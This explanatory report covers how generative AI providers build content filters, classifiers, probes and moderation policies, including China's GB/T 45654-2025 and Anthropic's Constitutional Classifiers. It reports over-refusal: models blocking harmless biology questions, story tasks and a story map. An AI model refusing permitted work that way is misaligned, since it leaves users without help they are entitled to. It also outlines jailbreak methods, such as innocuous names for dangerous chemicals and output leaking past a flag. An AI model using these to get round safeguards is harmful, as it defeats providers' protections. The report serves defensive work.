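# Content moderation and intent recognition as safety controls for generative AI services

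## What content filters and intent recognition do in a generative AI service

A generative AI service uses a model to produce text, images, audio or video in response to users' requests. The organisation that offers the service, the provider, usually adds checks around the model. Content filters scan users' requests and the model's answers, and block material that the provider's rules forbid. Intent recognition uses the request, the rest of the conversation, the account's history and other context to estimate what a user is trying to achieve. The two overlap because a question about a poison may come from a worried parent or a poisoner, and the words alone often do not show which.

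Most filters are classifiers, which are models that assign an input to a category, such as harmful or harmless, usually with a score. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, calls a classifier a "guardrail model" if it decides whether content is safe and, if not, which policy the content breaks. Guardrail models do not chat or carry out tasks for users.

In China, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets out what these checks should cover. Two state agencies issued it in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. It contains requirements for training data, models and safety measures, including detecting forbidden content in what users type. The Chinese word *ānquán* in its title means both "safety" and "security". The standard's own English title uses "security", while the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative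 Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), mostly uses "safety".

### The path of a request

A user who asks a chatbot which security tools can detect remote access to a company's computers might be a network administrator or an intruder.

Before any filter reads a question, the provider can check the account that sent it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model the company released in September 2026, describes a stricter setting for accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, and a programme that gives security professionals more help once they have verified who they are. An account check uses identity and past behaviour but not the current question, and it fails when somebody takes over a verified account. It can also fail to distinguish between users of an app that a business has built on the provider's programming interface. All of them may reach the provider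 through one account, unless the business attaches an identifier for each user, as OpenAI allows.

The input filter then checks the question before the model answers. *Content filtering overview* describes the filters around OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where classifiers sort each prompt by four kinds of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four levels of severity. The service rejects a prompt and returns an error if the customer's settings exclude its category and severity level. The question about remote access would very probably pass, since it contains nothing hateful, sexual or violent, though a filter aimed at cyberattacks might flag it. Because no answer exists yet, an input filter has to predict from the question alone how much harm an answer could do.

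If the question passes, the model may still decline to answer. Providers train models to refuse certain requests, and a model can draw on the whole conversation and what it has learned about the subject. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's trained refusals in biology separately from its external safeguards. The model scored 0.998 for safety on the most severe requests and 0.978 for answering benign ones. The shortfall in the benign score is over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking requests that should have received an answer.

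Users can also get around trained refusals with a jailbreak, a way of asking that gets a model to provide what its safeguards should withhold. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a domain. OpenAI ran a fixed set of adversarial prompts about high-risk biology against its models without their external filters. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, withheld unsafe help in 5.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 97.3%. OpenAI had built the prompts to defeat earlier models, so the low figure reflects a determined attack, not ordinary use. A model also has no access to a user's other conversations unless the provider supplies something from them. OpenAI has begun to do this with a mechanism it calls safety context, which brings together warning signs across conversations.

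The output filter checks the model's answer. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of 33 filters and other checking systems, tests output filters on cases where the model itself has failed to refuse. By this point the provider no longer has to guess what the model will write, but chatbots usually stream an answer piece by piece, so the user may receive part of it before the filter acts. On Azure, the stream runs until a classifier detects forbidden content, and the user keeps whatever arrived before that. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI has a classifier that reads the model's internal activations and can pause the stream while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, and the stream resumes if it is not.

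An output filter that checks only the answer can miss harm that depends on the question. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes attackers who got a model to use innocuous names for dangerous chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless without the request. Anthropic replaced its separate input and output filters with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. In tests with human attackers, this cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but increased the computation required by 50%.

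According to Microsoft's documentation, if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the only sign is an error message inside an otherwise normal response. A developer who does not check for that message will not know that the filter was off.

After answering the user, who may be an administrator or an intruder, the provider may store the exchange, which lets it compare conversations. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes a similar case in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or detection tools in a later one. Neither question reveals much on its own, but together they may point to a planned attack. Intent recognition therefore depends heavily on what the provider keeps.

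Providers disagree about how much customer data to keep. Anthropic requires business customers of its most capable models to accept 30 days of data retention. OpenAI offers eligible business customers zero data retention, under which it keeps neither prompts nor answers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the safety systems then in use for those customers judged each interaction on its own. OpenAI proposes adding automated analysis across interactions, using storage that the customer controls or encrypts. This analysis would send OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem, and its staff could not read the conversation behind an alert unless the customer shared it.

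Human review is the last check and covers the least material. Microsoft lets authorised employees read flagged prompts and answers and confirm or correct the classifier's result, unless it has approved the customer for modified monitoring. Reviewers can weigh context that isn't reflected in a score, but they mostly read material flagged by an automated check or a complaint, usually after the user has received the answer. They then decide whether to act on the account or, in rare cases, involve the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling the chatbot Claude about violent ideas. OpenAI announced more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The company gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how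 many alerts its staff dismissed or how many referrals proved justified.

### Why providers add checks outside the model

Filters cost money and sometimes block harmless requests, but they can stop jailbreaks that get past a model's own refusals. Anthropic found that its first Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on examples generated from a written set of rules, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. The later version adds about 1% to computing costs, and it refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real traffic.

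A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the one before it. OpenAI trains its models' refusals in biology separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how well the company's misuse monitor performed on a set of difficult biology cases. The monitor caught 87.7% from the prompt, 89.7% from the generated answer and 94.8% overall. If "overall" counts a case caught at either point, two checks with unrelated errors would have caught nearly 99%. In cybersecurity the figures were 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%, so reading the prompt as well as the answer added less than one percentage point. These results suggest that two filters from the same provider can miss many of the same cases.

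A provider can also change a filter without retraining the model. The Chinese standard's reference method calls for updating the keyword library at least once a week, and nobody retrains a large model that often. The advantage is smaller for probes, the small classifiers that read the generating model's internal activations. Those activations differ from model to model, so OpenAI has to retrain and retune its probes for each model.

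Being able to tune a filter separately from the model matters because refusal training is hard to control precisely. OpenAI's score for answering benign biology requests went from 0.848 in GPT-5.2 to 0.696 in GPT-5.4, then to 0.917 in GPT-5.5 and 0.989 in GPT-5.6 Sol, so customers doing legitimate biology got a noticeably different service with each release. A provider can adjust a filter separately for one category of harm or one group of customers. Microsoft, for example, sets the default threshold for hate, violence and sexual content at medium severity. However, refusal training is becoming more adjustable too. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary that the company can switch on for riskier accounts.

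Filters are also easier to audit than a model's own refusals, at least in principle. The provider can log and count a filter's decisions and compare them with human judgements, whereas a refusal inside a model's answer first has to be recognised as one. Outsiders can also run the same test cases through many filters. Waibl and colleagues did this, but had to leave out Anthropic's classifiers because the company runs them around its own models and does not offer them separately. Outside auditors need the provider's cooperation to test filters of that kind.

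Another argument for external checks is that people can modify models. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can remove a model's refusals. Ansari (2026) surveyed twenty ways of governing AI systems in use in *Beyond Training* and concluded that fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model, while controls on the platform around it can persist. Those controls last only as long as the platform's operator runs them, and someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer can leave the filter out.

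### How this differs from moderating social media

Some content moderation methods used on social media carry over directly to generative AI services. For example, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company compares digital fingerprints of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. For most other content, the methods carry over less directly.

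A chatbot service has to decide whether an answer is harmful within moments, before or while delivering it. The only reader is the person who asked for the answer. Someone who wanted harmful instructions has no reason to complain about them, and deleting them once they are on that person's screen achieves little. On a social network, by contrast, other users can report a harmful post, and a moderator can remove it the next day and still limit how many more people read it.

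That limits which filters a provider can use. Waibl and colleagues compare two hypothetical filters. One catches 95% of harmful cases but costs a dollar per call and adds three seconds. The other catches 90%, costs a tenth of a cent per call and takes a tenth of a second. For a service with a million requests a day, the first would cost a million dollars daily and the second a thousand.

Because chatbot conversations are private, outsiders have difficulty checking the provider's work. Drawing on his time as a co-founder of Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, Belli (2026) argues in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that researchers can study a social media algorithm from outside by collecting what it shows, at least for public profiles. Only the user and the platform can read a chatbot conversation, so an outside audit may need users to donate their data. Belli advocates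 regulation, but this part of his argument is hard to dispute.

A chatbot provider can influence content while the model is producing it, whereas a social network can only show, restrict or remove a finished post. For instance, when an Anthropic classifier detects a likely attempt to make spam or malware, the company can add instructions that steer the model's reply, so the user may get a safe answer instead of a refusal.

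### How to measure a filter

A filter's quality depends on how often it lets harmful requests through and how often it stops harmless ones. The provider sets the balance between these errors by choosing a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a request. The table shows results for a hypothetical filter at one threshold, based on 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
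|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless requests | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All requests | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the check flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 18 of 67, or about 27%. Nearly three quarters of the flagged cases therefore involve people who did nothing wrong, even though recall is high and the false positive rate is low.

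A higher threshold would flag fewer requests of both kinds. If it flagged 14 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones, precision would rise to 58% and recall would drop to 70%.

A filter's precision depends on how common harm is, so a test set with a much larger share of harmful requests than real traffic can badly overstate it. Waibl and colleagues' input test has 1,100 harmful requests and 300 benign ones. On that mixture, the filter in the table would reach a precision of 98.5% with the same recall and false positive rate. Real traffic is mostly harmless. OpenAI estimated before release that 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. If the same filter were applied to that traffic, about one in every 650 flags would be correct.

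Recall alone is weak evidence that a filter works well, because a filter that flagged everything would score 100%. OpenAI reports recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity for its GPT-5.6 monitor. These results are more impressive because the test cases were deliberately difficult, but OpenAI gives no false positive rate with them, so readers can't tell how many harmless requests the monitor also stopped.

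Both false positives and the model's own caution cause over-refusal. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports examples of over-refusal, though it was not designed to measure it. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused four of the benchmark's harmless creative tasks as "violative cyber content" and repeated that label over several attempts. An OpenAI image model refused to draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital.

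Users encounter the filters and the model as one service, so testing them together gives a better picture of the user's experience than scoring any one part. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's models with safeguards in place. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and 1% of the benign ones. GPT-6 Astra refused more of both, at 82.9% and 4.7%.

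## Writing the rules: what to refuse and what to answer

To score those refusals, SecureBio first had to decide which requests a model should refuse. A provider has to decide this for every subject its users raise, and write rules that a classifier or reviewer can apply to one request at a time. The law determines only part of what those rules should be. A statute may forbid the sale of a drug but leave open whether a chatbot may explain how people make it. Other rules are the provider's own choice, such as a ban on erotica in a country where it is legal.

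A workable category needs a definition, exceptions and a ruling for doubtful cases. It also needs a stated scope: the user's request, the model's answer or both. Published rules vary greatly in how much of this they include.

### Lists, definitions and constitutions

Appendix A of the Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025 lists 31 risks in five groups, summarised here from the translation by CSET.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
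|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, breaches of privacy |
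| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful content in, for example, medical information services |

Most of the entries are short phrases without definitions, and four are catch-alls such as "other commercial violations". Under the standard's reference method, the provider must write down how to recognise each risk. The entries do not name chemical or biological weapons, so a provider has to place instructions for making one under terrorism, national security or a catch-all. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise based on the 2024 draft, reports that an earlier technical document told developers to pay attention to such weapons and that the draft dropped the passage.

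Llama Guard 4, a filter model from Meta that anyone can download, has 14 categories, each defined in a sentence or two. Meta based the categories on a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium. In the version of the documentation that NVIDIA hosts, several definitions cover responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" something, such as a violent crime. These definitions therefore allow an answer to discuss a murder but not to help someone commit one.

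Operators can replace these definitions with their own, as Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains, but the filter may not follow the new wording. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared Llama Guard with Llama 4, a general-purpose model from the same family, on the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard often labelled insults and nudity as safe even though the policy defined both, while Llama 4 followed the policy on insults. Providers that rewrite a filter's categories need to retest the filter on their own examples.

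A constitution here is a document that states in ordinary language what the service permits and forbids. Under the one behind Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, the model should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) describe a longer kind of constitution that they developed at Cisco. Each category has its own document, and the one for harassment runs to more than 300 lines. Under it, a case can be harassment only if it involves a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour. The document also contains worked examples, boundaries with neighbouring categories, rulings on ambiguous cases and an instruction on how readily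 to flag when in doubt.

Berlin and Swanda's constitutions require separate verdicts on intent and content. If a user requests a defamatory message about a colleague and the model refuses, the conversation contains harmful intent but no harmful content. If a user innocently requests a summary of an online discussion and the summary repeats abuse from it, the reverse is true. A consumer chatbot might act only on the content, while a company's security team might also want a record of the intent. A filter with a single "harassment" label cannot support both policies.

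A list like China's is useful for checking that no subject is missing, and short definitions like Llama Guard's let a provider start quickly. Only a constitution describes in any detail what a reviewer should allow. Writing one for every category takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to start with the categories where a wrong refusal and a wrong answer would both cause serious problems.

### The Chinese rule on refusing and answering

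The Chinese standard also has a general rule that a model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously induce illegal and unhealthy information, and must answer all others. The model should therefore answer in doubtful cases. The standard does not define "obviously", so the provider has to decide which questions qualify.

"Illegal and unhealthy information" mainly means the 29 risks in the first four groups. But the reference test for refusals requires questions on only the 17 risks in the first two groups. A provider could therefore pass it without showing that its model refuses to defame anyone or disclose a trade secret.

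The standard also requires a second set of questions, which the model should not refuse. They cover subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A model may refuse at most 5% of them, so it cannot pass by avoiding Chinese history altogether. A specialised service, such as a cooking assistant, can move subjects outside its field to the set it must refuse.

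Answers to those permitted questions must still avoid the 31 risks, including harm to the national image. A question about Chinese history may therefore get a fluent answer that leaves out what the state does not want said, and users may find the omission harder to notice than a refusal.

The list includes political censorship. The standard's stated purpose is to set "safety baselines" in response to new cybersecurity risks, mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. It supports the registration of such services under 2023 rules. Zou's *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* describes those rules as aimed particularly at the safety and security of information content.

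The translators were more critical in CSET's *Technical Documentation of National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity*, a translation of the standard's 2024 predecessor. They note that some of the risks it lists, such as algorithmic bias and copyright infringement, are widely recognised internationally, but they write that its guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history are specific to "the tightly censored Chinese internet". Bit Wise goes further and calls political censorship the standard's "bottom line", because many of the tests concentrate on the first two groups.

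The final text supports that reading, although the first group also includes terrorism and ethnic hatred, which many other countries restrict. Providers elsewhere can also pair questions to refuse with questions to answer, without adopting China's choice of subjects.

### A worked example: household chemicals

Household chemicals are a dual-use subject because the facts that prevent an accident can also help someone cause harm. Refusing every question about dangerous mixtures would leave people less safe at home. A provider could divide the subject like this.

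| Ruling | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Answer | Safe storage, warning labels, which products not to mix, symptoms of exposure, first aid |
| Answer with limits | Why a mixture is dangerous, how investigators recognise a poisoning, classroom chemistry; no quantities or conditions that would make a harmful release more effective |
| Refuse | Instructions for producing, concentrating or releasing a toxic gas to hurt someone, or for hiding a poisoning |

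These rulings cover the easy cases. The provider should also write down its rulings on borderline cases, with a reason for each, so that the next reviewer does not have to decide the same cases again.

| Borderline case | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A parent asks what to do after a child has swallowed a cleaning product | Answer at once and direct the parent to a poison centre or emergency services | Delay could harm the child, and first aid is of little use to a poisoner |
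| A user asks whether a mixture is safe to use indoors | Answer, with a clear warning if it is not | False reassurance could injure someone |
| A novelist wants a realistic poisoning scene | Describe the symptoms and the investigation, but leave out a workable method | A method works the same outside the novel |
| A teacher wants a demonstration that gives off gas | Refer to published school demonstrations and their safety rules, and do not help to scale them up | The provider usually cannot check that the user is a teacher |
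| A user who has mentioned suicide asks which products are dangerous together | Withhold the combinations and offer crisis support | The earlier message changes the ruling on a question that would normally get an answer |

A ready-made taxonomy would not settle all of these cases. In Llama Guard 4, the refused requests could fall under violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons or self-harm. In the documentation hosted by NVIDIA, the "specialized advice" category includes statements that dangerous activities or objects are safe, so an answer that wrongly describes a dangerous mixture as safe falls under it. The same category in Meta's developer guide covers only financial, medical and legal advice. In the Chinese standard, the closest match is probably endangering another person's health, which is outside the groups that the refusal test has to cover.

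### Vague categories

A vague rule leaves each model or reviewer to decide what it covers. *CoPE* (2025), which describes a small model for labelling content, contrasts a ban on "offensive content about protected groups" with a ban on calls for violence against members of listed groups, where the policy defines what counts as a call for violence. The second rule is easier to apply but much narrower, since many insults contain no call for violence. The model's developers revised their policies until raters reached an agreement score of at least 0.9. A provider that rewrites a rule to get more agreement should check what the new version no longer forbids.

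To measure how much a detailed document helps, Berlin and Swanda had six AI models label a sample of real ChatGPT conversations, first with a one-paragraph definition and then with a full constitution. Using the paragraph on harassment, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 47.2 of every 1,000 conversations about whether harmful content was present. With the constitution, this fell to 1.5. The researchers weighted the results on the basis that 8.8 in every 1,000 conversations involved harassment, so the short definition led to about five times as many disagreements as there were conversations involving harassment.

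However, agreement does not make a rule right. The first version of the harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures. On a standard set of harmful requests, it missed 26 cases of harassment (65%), including 17 requests to fabricate defamatory material about named politicians. All four human annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment. After a series of narrow amendments, the constitution still missed 48%.

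Model judges can also react to parts of a policy that should not affect their verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), researchers added version numbers and notes from a review committee to a policy's text. This changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the model, mostly from safe to unsafe. Providers should therefore keep administrative notes out of the copy that the model reads, and rerun their tests after any edit.

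A definition may also fail to separate helping with a subject from mentioning it. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared two models as judges of the same answers. A model from the Qwen family flagged general explanations of lock-picking, while Llama Guard 3 let them pass. Llama Guard flagged some refusals because they named the harmful thing the model was declining to do. A written ruling on each of these cases would at least let reviewers tell which judge was wrong.

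Leaving the rules to the model does not avoid the problem, because the rules vary from model to model. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) prompted four models for their own safety policies in 45 categories and sorted the rules into types, such as absolute or dependent on context. The type was the same across all four models in only five categories.

### Overlapping categories

Some lists mix different kinds of category. *AgentDoG* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy for AI agents, criticises earlier taxonomies for treating "prompt injection" and "unauthorized access" as alternatives. Prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page redirect a model, is a source of risk, while unauthorised access is something the agent then does. One incident can involve both, so a reviewer who may choose only one label has to omit either the source or the action.

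Harms can also overlap. Berlin and Swanda's four annotators saw a request for an anonymous note insulting a Jewish classmate with racial slurs. It met all the conditions for harassment, but only two of them labelled it that way. The researchers suspect the other two filed it under hate speech instead. A simple remedy is to ask a separate yes-or-no question for each category and let a case have several labels.

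### Differences between countries and languages

Policies can define the same category differently, as they do with text that demeans people for their profession. The Chinese standard lists discrimination by occupation as a risk, but the definition of hate in AILuminate, a safety test from MLCommons, permits such text. OpenAI's definition counts hateful content about groups without protected status, such as chess players, as harassment. Llama Guard's hate category names caste and sexual orientation, which the Chinese list omits, but not age or occupation, which the Chinese list includes. A provider serving several countries can maintain separate policies or apply the strictest rule to everyone, but the strictest rule would refuse some users things that their own law allows.

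Qwen3Guard, an open filter from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, has a category for "politically sensitive topics". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines these as deliberate, demonstrably untrue claims about government actions, historical events or public figures that could cause harm. On the team's own test of politically sensitive Chinese prompts, its largest filter had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 88.6 out of 100 in strict mode, compared with 19.8 for Llama Guard 3. Poor performance in Chinese is unlikely to explain all of the gap, because Llama Guard scored 70.3 on a more general set of prompts translated into Chinese. Llama Guard's only political category is false information about elections.

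Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", for cases that reasonable policies might treat differently. Strict mode counts these cases as unsafe and loose mode counts them as safe. On a test set called Aegis, the largest Qwen3Guard filter scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode, but on OpenAI's moderation test set it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. Much of a filter's score can therefore depend on whether its policy matches the test's. Meta leaves rival filters out of Llama Guard 4's published comparisons for this reason.

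Translating a policy does not guarantee that a service will apply it equally in every language. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) put 8,270 harmful prompts into Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties. Some models became safer in dialect and others less safe, and overall scores could hide a decline in a single category. Providers need worked examples in the dialects their users write in, since formal Arabic alone would miss such a decline. The only evidence here for French is an anecdote. In *Whose Safety?*, Isackson (2026) reports that Google's Gemini refused to answer a question he asked in French about unrest in Paris but answered a similar one in English. The questions were not identical, so the language may not have been the cause.

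### What annotators' disagreements reveal

Annotators, who may be people or AI models, apply the rules to examples so that a provider can train and test its filters. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI models that labelled answers about drugs and weapons without detailed guidelines. Each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the answers.

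The research distinguishes three causes of disagreement among annotators. An annotator may misunderstand the task, which calls for better instructions or training. The policy may be ambiguous and need rewriting. Or annotators may hold different values, and the provider has to decide whose view to follow. A majority vote produces a label in all three cases but doesn't show which problem occurred.

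To tell the causes apart, Oesterling and colleagues fitted simple rules to each annotator's past labels and compared them with rules fitted to experts' labels. They applied this method to 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. Some raters had marked conversations unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the policy did not settle whether changing the subject was enough.

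Berlin and Swanda's examples show why a provider should examine the cases on which annotators disagree. Their constitution for non-violent crime covers piracy, yet three of four annotators did not flag a request for a free copy of a copyrighted film, and about 100 similar cases had the same result. The researchers say the annotators followed intuition instead of the document. That is probably correct, but when most annotators reject a rule, the provider should also ask whether it wants to enforce that rule. In another case, only one annotator flagged a request for an article claiming that historians had exaggerated the death toll of the Armenian genocide. More training would not have helped, because the hate-speech constitution had no rule on genocide denial.

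AI models may apply a long document more consistently than people do. On non-violent crime, three human annotators were not unanimous in 301 of every 1,000 cases, compared with 84 for three AI models reading the same constitution. Berlin and Swanda conclude that people should write the rules and models should apply them. But people still need to label a sample, because models that agree with each other can share a mistake, and the human labels exposed the gap in the first harassment rule.

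Some developers keep annotators' disagreement in their data. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a Polish filter, is trained on the percentage of annotators who put a text in a category. For testing, a text counts as belonging to a category if at least 60% of annotators put it there. The percentages preserve the difference between clear and doubtful cases, but the provider still needs a rule in its written policy for texts that half the annotators consider harmful.

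The Chinese standard requires annotators to pass an assessment and bars them from reviewing their own labels. At least one reviewer must approve every safety label, while labels used to train a model on ordinary tasks need only spot checks. According to Bit Wise, providers submit their annotation rules to the authorities when they register a service. When a reviewer changes a label, the provider should keep the original and the reason for the change, because such disagreements can show that a rule is unclear.

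## Building the filters: keyword lists, classifiers, language-model judges and probes

Once a provider has written its rules and labelled some examples, it can build filters to apply the rules. Keyword lists, which search for forbidden words, need the least computation. Language-model judges, which process the provider's policy again for every check, need the most. Probes add almost no computation, but building one requires access to the generating model's internals.

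### Keyword lists

A keyword filter compares text with a list of words, phrases or patterns and flags any match. It needs no training and hardly any computing power. A provider can add a new term within minutes, and a reviewer can see at once why the filter flagged a message.

Keyword lists make simple mistakes. In 1996, residents of the English town of Scunthorpe could not sign up for AOL because its profanity filter matched four letters inside the town's name (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*). Matching only whole words would have prevented this, but a word list still does not account for the writer's intent. A list that included the names of cleaning products would flag a message from a parent whose child had just swallowed one, but miss a message from a poisoner who described the product without naming it. The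 filter also misses misspellings, slang and words in other languages until somebody adds them to the list.

Keyword lists are most useful for strings that have almost no innocent use, such as the address of a website that distributes abuse images. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, suggests blocking such addresses and search terms once a service has clear rules and a way for users to report problems. If a word has many innocent uses, it is better to respond to a match by running a more accurate filter than by refusing.

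### Hash matching

Providers use digital fingerprints made by perceptual hashing to find known images of child sexual abuse. A perceptual fingerprint stays similar when someone resizes or compresses the picture, whereas an ordinary file checksum changes completely if a single pixel changes.

The provider needs both matching software, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA or Meta's PDQ, and a list of fingerprints. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain maintain such lists. Some suppliers offer only the software or only the list, so a small company may have to deal with two organisations before it can check anything.

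A hash match is strong evidence, since a person has already examined the original image. But hash matching cannot find new images, and everything an image generator produces is new, so on a generative AI service it is mainly useful for checking uploads. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes users who upload abuse images and ask the chatbot for detailed descriptions of them. The company checks uploads against a list of known hashes and also runs a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to find abuse images that are not on the list.

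Classifiers for new abuse images are hard to build because possessing the training material is a crime in most countries. Some developers avoid the problem by combining a nudity detector with an age estimator. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, this combination misses abuse in which the child's face is out of view or the nudity is not explicit. A classifier trained on real cases can detect more signs of abuse. OpenAI trained one with access-controlled data from NCMEC and released it to vetted organisations in November 2026.

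OpenAI estimates that its new CSAM classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive images, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Reviewers would then have about half as many images to check.

The classifier flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, praise the company for publishing the gap and call on it to investigate the cause. They point out that rival developers publish no comparable figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether another tool would protect Black children better. A provider choosing an image classifier should ask for recall by group, because overall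 recall would not have revealed this serious weakness.

General moderation tools do not fill the gap either. In OpenAI's free Moderation API, which scores content for developers, the category for sexual content involving minors covers only text.

### Fine-tuned classifiers

Developers usually make a text classifier by fine-tuning an existing language model on labelled examples so that it returns a flag or a score instead of a written answer. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model behind the Moderation API returns an overall flag, a flag and score for each category, and a note of whether the text or the image triggered a flag.

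This kind of classifier responds to patterns of meaning as well as to words, so it can catch a rephrased request and let through a harmless sentence that contains an alarming term. But training fixes the policy inside the model, so the provider needs new examples and has to retrain the model whenever it changes a rule.

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, are a well-documented example of the process. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues began with a constitution that listed both restricted and permitted content, for example on chemical weapons. They found the permitted list essential for keeping over-refusal down.

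They then needed examples, but real requests for help with chemical weapons are rare. They used a "helpful-only" model, one trained to help but not to refuse, to write requests covering every category in the rules. The same model wrote harmful and harmless answers to those requests, and a second model removed any refusals.

The researchers then used augmentation to create more examples from the existing ones without changing their labels. They translated and paraphrased the examples, varied the instructions around them and applied known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. They also gave a model descriptions of known attacks and had it invent new ones, including attacks spread over several messages. To balance the dataset, they added a large pool of ordinary harmless requests, collected from contractors instead of from customers.

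They fine-tuned two classifiers on this material. The input classifier judged the whole request at once. The output classifier's task was harder because it had to judge the answer while the model was still writing it. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed the threshold, the system stopped the output.

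Training had to match that use. A service cannot undo its decision to stop an answer, so the outcome depends on the highest score so far, not the latest one. But if a model is trained on the highest score alone, it learns from only one token in each answer, and training can become unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore began by training on every token's own score and gradually shifted to the highest score so far over the first three quarters of training.

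Providers should test how quickly the stream stops after the classifier flags an answer, as well as how accurately the classifier scores it. During testing, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found that a programming error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

The first working version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made it useless as a product. To fix this, the researchers greatly expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds, added more kinds of augmentation and built the classifiers from a smaller model. The improved version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 refusals in the 5,000 real conversations sampled, and 23.7% to computing costs. The extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, so they affected chemists and chemistry students more than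 other users.

Later accounts, including *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), often treat the 0.38% as the total refusal rate and compare it with the next generation's 0.05%. But that paper's own implementation of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so most of the apparent sevenfold improvement probably comes from different thresholds and ways of measuring. The reduction in compute was much larger, and more of it came from the design.

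Sharma and colleagues also found that classifiers caught more jailbreaks at the same false positive rate when they were larger or trained on more data. A provider with a small model and a few thousand training examples therefore probably won't match Anthropic's results by copying the method.

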